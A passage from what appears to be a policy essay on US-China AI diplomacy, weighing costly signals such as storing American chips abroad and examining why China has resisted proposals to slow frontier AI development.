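| Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The ability to strike first with them | Engineers would have to define aggression in terms a machine could recognize |
| Ease chip controls on China | Part of its lead in compute | China could use the chips to race ahead or strengthen its army |
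| Pause frontier training before China does | Months of its lead | China could keep training and catch up |

Storing chips abroad is the most interesting of these for an AI agreement. American companies could keep using the chips over the internet, but the host country could seize or destroy them if America broke its word. Patell and Guest see this as a reducible cost that could last indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money would lose its effect as soon as America got it back. If America attacked a rival, it would have to capture the chips at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Storing chips abroad might also help with verification, since inspectors could count them there without entering an American laboratory.

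It is hard to choose how many chips to send abroad. A few thousand would not deter a government that expected to dominate the world, but Congress would hardly agree to send most of the country's AI industry abroad. Patell and Guest think the US government would be very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

Stronger guarantees would make domination impossible rather than just harder. America could, in principle, build only AI systems that can't design decisive weapons or that always refuse to. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that America had no secret model without the restriction. A system that is good at ordinary science might also invent something dangerous anyway.

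Patell and Guest are more optimistic when they drop the assumption that America is certain to gain overwhelming power. Chinese leaders may doubt that such power is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to destroy them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise might need to hold only until then. Several modest measures together might then make them feel safe enough not to attack. The Cold War offers a precedent, since the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

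An agreement to limit AI would probably require more trust from a Chinese leader than a decision not to start a war, which only avoids a terrible risk. By signing a limit, the leader would give up a chance to catch up with America and would rely on America to obey the same rule.

Signals can also contradict each other. CSET warns that sending several at once may confuse the audience, and that companies may think about costs differently from their government. In November 2026, Bessent described plans to exchange testing methods with China, and six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Anthropic took on a real burden when it decided to admit outside evaluators, but that decision couldn't show what the US government intended. Chinese readers may not distinguish between the company and the government. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study which found that after Google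 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's abilities and American state power.

### Other reasons for China to refuse

Washington has never offered to slow AI down, so China has had no such offer to respond to. We still have to explain why Amodei's plan was received with hostility, why China hasn't proposed a slowdown itself, and why it refused earlier treaties on weapons and ozone. Chinese officials may believe that America is trying to contain them. They may also be bargaining, doubt that AI is dangerous, or put economic growth first.

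A Chinese official who believed the United States was trying to contain China would likely turn down even useful offers if they gave Washington leverage over China. China's hesitation over H200 chips fits this belief, though China was also protecting its own chipmakers. Its readiness to join the AI talks and publicize them fits less well. The best evidence would be what Chinese leaders say privately about American motives, but that is secret.

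If the complaints were a bargaining position, China should say what it wanted and become more cooperative once it got it, as it did over ozone. Xi also reportedly asked for looser chip controls in September 2026. But China left the controls out of that year's published texts on AI, although linking the two would have been an obvious way to bargain. It may have been doing so in the trade talks instead. The H200 sales also fit this explanation poorly, because Washington offered China part of what it wanted and China hesitated, though it might have been holding out for better terms.

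Disbelief in the danger is the weakest explanation of Chinese government policy, because regulators and *Qiushi* have both warned Chinese readers about loss of control. If officials didn't believe in the danger, they would be expected to warn only foreigners, if anyone. Some commentators, such as Li Yong, do seem to think the danger is an excuse. Officials might instead think that it is real but distant, or that testing and monitoring will be enough. That would explain why they are writing rules for AI agents but have not limited how much computing power a company may use for training.

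A government that put growth first would resist limits that slowed it, even if its own regulators proposed them. In 2023, for example, China's Cyberspace Administration softened its draft rules on generative AI after scholars and companies objected. Those rules were China's own, so fear of containment can't explain the opposition to them, although competition with ChatGPT probably influenced the decision. Xi's demand that AI develop both fast and steadily also suggests a concern for growth. But the government has not always put growth first, as its strict regulation of technology companies from about 2020 to 2022 shows.

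China's desire for economic growth is probably a bigger reason it has not proposed an AI slowdown than the belief that other countries want to contain it. That belief better explains its anger at the chip controls and Chinese commentators' suspicion of Amodei's essay. The same official can want growth and believe that China is being contained, and can exaggerate either one when bargaining.

China's response to an offer would help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Washington proposed that both countries delay their next frontier models by six months, with inspections, and kept its chip controls. An official who was bargaining would ask for chips in return, while one convinced that America wanted to contain China might reject the offer outright. If Washington then eased the controls somewhat, both should become more interested. An official who doubted the danger or cared mainly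 about growth would want the chips but still resist the delay, unless the chips were worth more to Chinese companies than the six months they would lose.
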